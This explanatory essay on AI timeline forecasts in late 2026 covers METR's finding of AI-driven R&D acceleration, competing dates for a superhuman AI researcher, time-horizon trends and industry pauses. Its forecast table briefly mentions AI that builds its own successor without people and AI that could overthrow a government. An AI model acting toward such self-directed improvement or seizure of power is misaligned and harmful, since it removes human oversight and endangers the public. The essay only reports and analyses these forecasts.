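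On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

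This is stronger evidence of feedback than any available in September, when Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace. Outsiders could hardly have found it themselves, because it depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump with no lasting change in the trend. He adds that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

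But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

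Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Since the overall pace only doubled, either they overestimated the gain or most of the extra work didn't lead to better models. A doubled pace also doesn't show that acceleration will sustain itself, although METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop it.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecasts forward sharply. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. Under even their most aggressive model, from less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately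 slowed development.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of how well AI chooses research directions gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in staff's self-reported productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These results are less independent than they look, because they rely largely on METR's report and Anthropic's data. The researchers published quickly, warned of possible errors and couldn't determine why their earlier model had failed.

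### Current forecasts

Other forecasters use different milestones. Anthropic made its prediction in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and The Decoder reported Jack Clark's estimates in May. OpenAI restated its target in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable* (September 2026) describes a paper by more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

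Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, gave the most alarming estimate, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Head Topics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* reports the estimate from an interview on 16 November. He based it on METR's findings and on the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

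Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, listed two relevant questions in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date or probability | Condition or status |
|---|---|---|---|
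| Anthropic | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | If the trend holds |
| Jack Clark | AI builds its own successor with no people involved | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | Personal estimate |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
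| Paul Christiano | AI far surpasses people and could overthrow a government | About one in three within a year | Development continues at its current pace |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| More than 20 researchers | AI automates research projects that take months | Mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolation |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Combined user forecast |
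| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Combined user forecast |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Medians if it happens before 2100 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. The two Metaculus forecasts are four years apart, although similar numbers of people made them. The later milestone requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Anthropic and the expert panel could also both be right, since AI might handle weeks-long tasks in 2027 and still do worse than good professionals in some occupations for another twenty years.

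Differences in definition don't explain the whole gap, however. Lifland and colleagues' "all white-collar work" is close to the panel's "every mainly non-physical occupation", yet they give it roughly even odds before 2028, while the panel's median is around 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a few months of news can hardly explain a gap of two decades.

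Disagreement about feedback probably accounts for much of the remaining difference between forecasts. In the growth model with two exponents, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 delayed a thousandfold improvement by about three years but a billionfold one by more than forty. Two people who disagree about λ might therefore nearly agree on when AI will automate coding but differ by decades on a much more advanced milestone. They might also disagree about whether skill at AI research carries over to other jobs, which Reed doubts.

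In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a later post, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50 percent. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development. He also thinks people overreacted to METR's report after ignoring months of similar claims from the companies.

### What time horizons can show

Several of these forecasts extend a trend in METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate changes with the time the tasks take people. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and at least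 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at around four months.

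Going from 16 hours in March 2026 to 2,000 hours, or a year of work, takes seven doublings. AI would get there in November 2027 if each doubling took 89 days, in July 2028 if it took four months, and in April 2030 if it took seven months. The four-month trend gives 128 hours, or about three working weeks, by March 2027, which fits Anthropic's forecast. *AI 2027* suggested that if the trend sped up, AI could by then complete software tasks lasting years with 80 percent reliability, which would require much faster growth.

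METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its set has too few long tasks. This makes it hard to tell whether the trend has sped up, just when the answer matters most. The tasks also have clear goals and scoring, unlike much company work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* points out that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. The forecasters came to prefer coding uplift largely for this reason.

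One of *AI 2027*'s authors said in an Alignment Forum discussion that they had formed their views and mostly finished writing before METR published its graph. The graph therefore offered a later check on the story's dates. Critics sometimes treat the story as an extrapolation of the graph, and the supporting timelines forecast did use it.

### Why forecasts say so little about collectives

Time horizons describe how one agent performs on one task. A team might finish a year's work by dividing it into shorter pieces and checking each one, even if no member has a one-year horizon. Or a model with a very long horizon might gain nothing from teammates. METR's trend can't distinguish between these cases.

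The popular milestones also don't specify whether AI agents communicate. A company could fulfil the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher by replacing its researchers with either 100,000 agents that never communicate or a hivemind. Forecasters have practical reasons for choosing such milestones. Replacing a worker is easy to understand, and companies already test individual models, which costs far less than comparing 10,000 connected agents with 10,000 separate ones.

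A testable forecast about collectives would have to specify what connecting the agents adds. For example, a forecaster could predict that by the end of 2028, a hundred agents with a common memory will solve twice as many research problems as a hundred separate agents with the same computing power. A forecaster could also predict how much AI research speeds up when the number of agents doubles and the number of chips stays fixed, which would help to estimate λ. *AI 2027* comes closest, since it gives numbers of copies and describes memory banks, but it doesn't estimate how much slower OpenBrain would progress without the sharing.

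### Forecasts that assume maximum speed

The pauses of 2026 exposed another weakness, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged in August: the forecasters had not made clear whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. From then on, they would forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. If a company misses such a date because it stopped training for six months, the forecast is not necessarily wrong.

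The pauses so far have been too short or too narrow to move most forecast dates by much. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, during which other research continued. If time horizons double every four months, even a two-week halt to all progress would leave them only about 8 percent shorter than otherwise. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, but The Indian Express reports that the company completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October.

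OpenAI's pause in late September was broader, also covering other training, evaluation and tool use by the company's most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. If AI agents do much of the research, stopping them also delays the next improvement, so a pause slows progress more as this feedback gets stronger. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. The Random Archivist, in *2027*, a personal blog, reports that OpenAI rated the new model "High" for its ability to improve AI.

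A long pause across the industry could push back every date in the table, and some of the forecasters want one. Christiano has called for a pause in work on AI capabilities until it is safe to continue, and Lifland and colleagues want at least a substantial slowdown. If they succeed and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, nobody will know whether one would have appeared otherwise. Their forecasts would then be hard to grade except by earlier measurements, such as the speed-up to which their August model had given a low probability.

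Outsiders would also need to know whether a company had slowed down. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published the history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, and proposed using it to pace development. Regular figures from every laboratory would help forecasters tell a deliberate delay from a wrong prediction. But perplexity measures the initial training on text, so it could miss gains from reinforcement learning or from agents working together.
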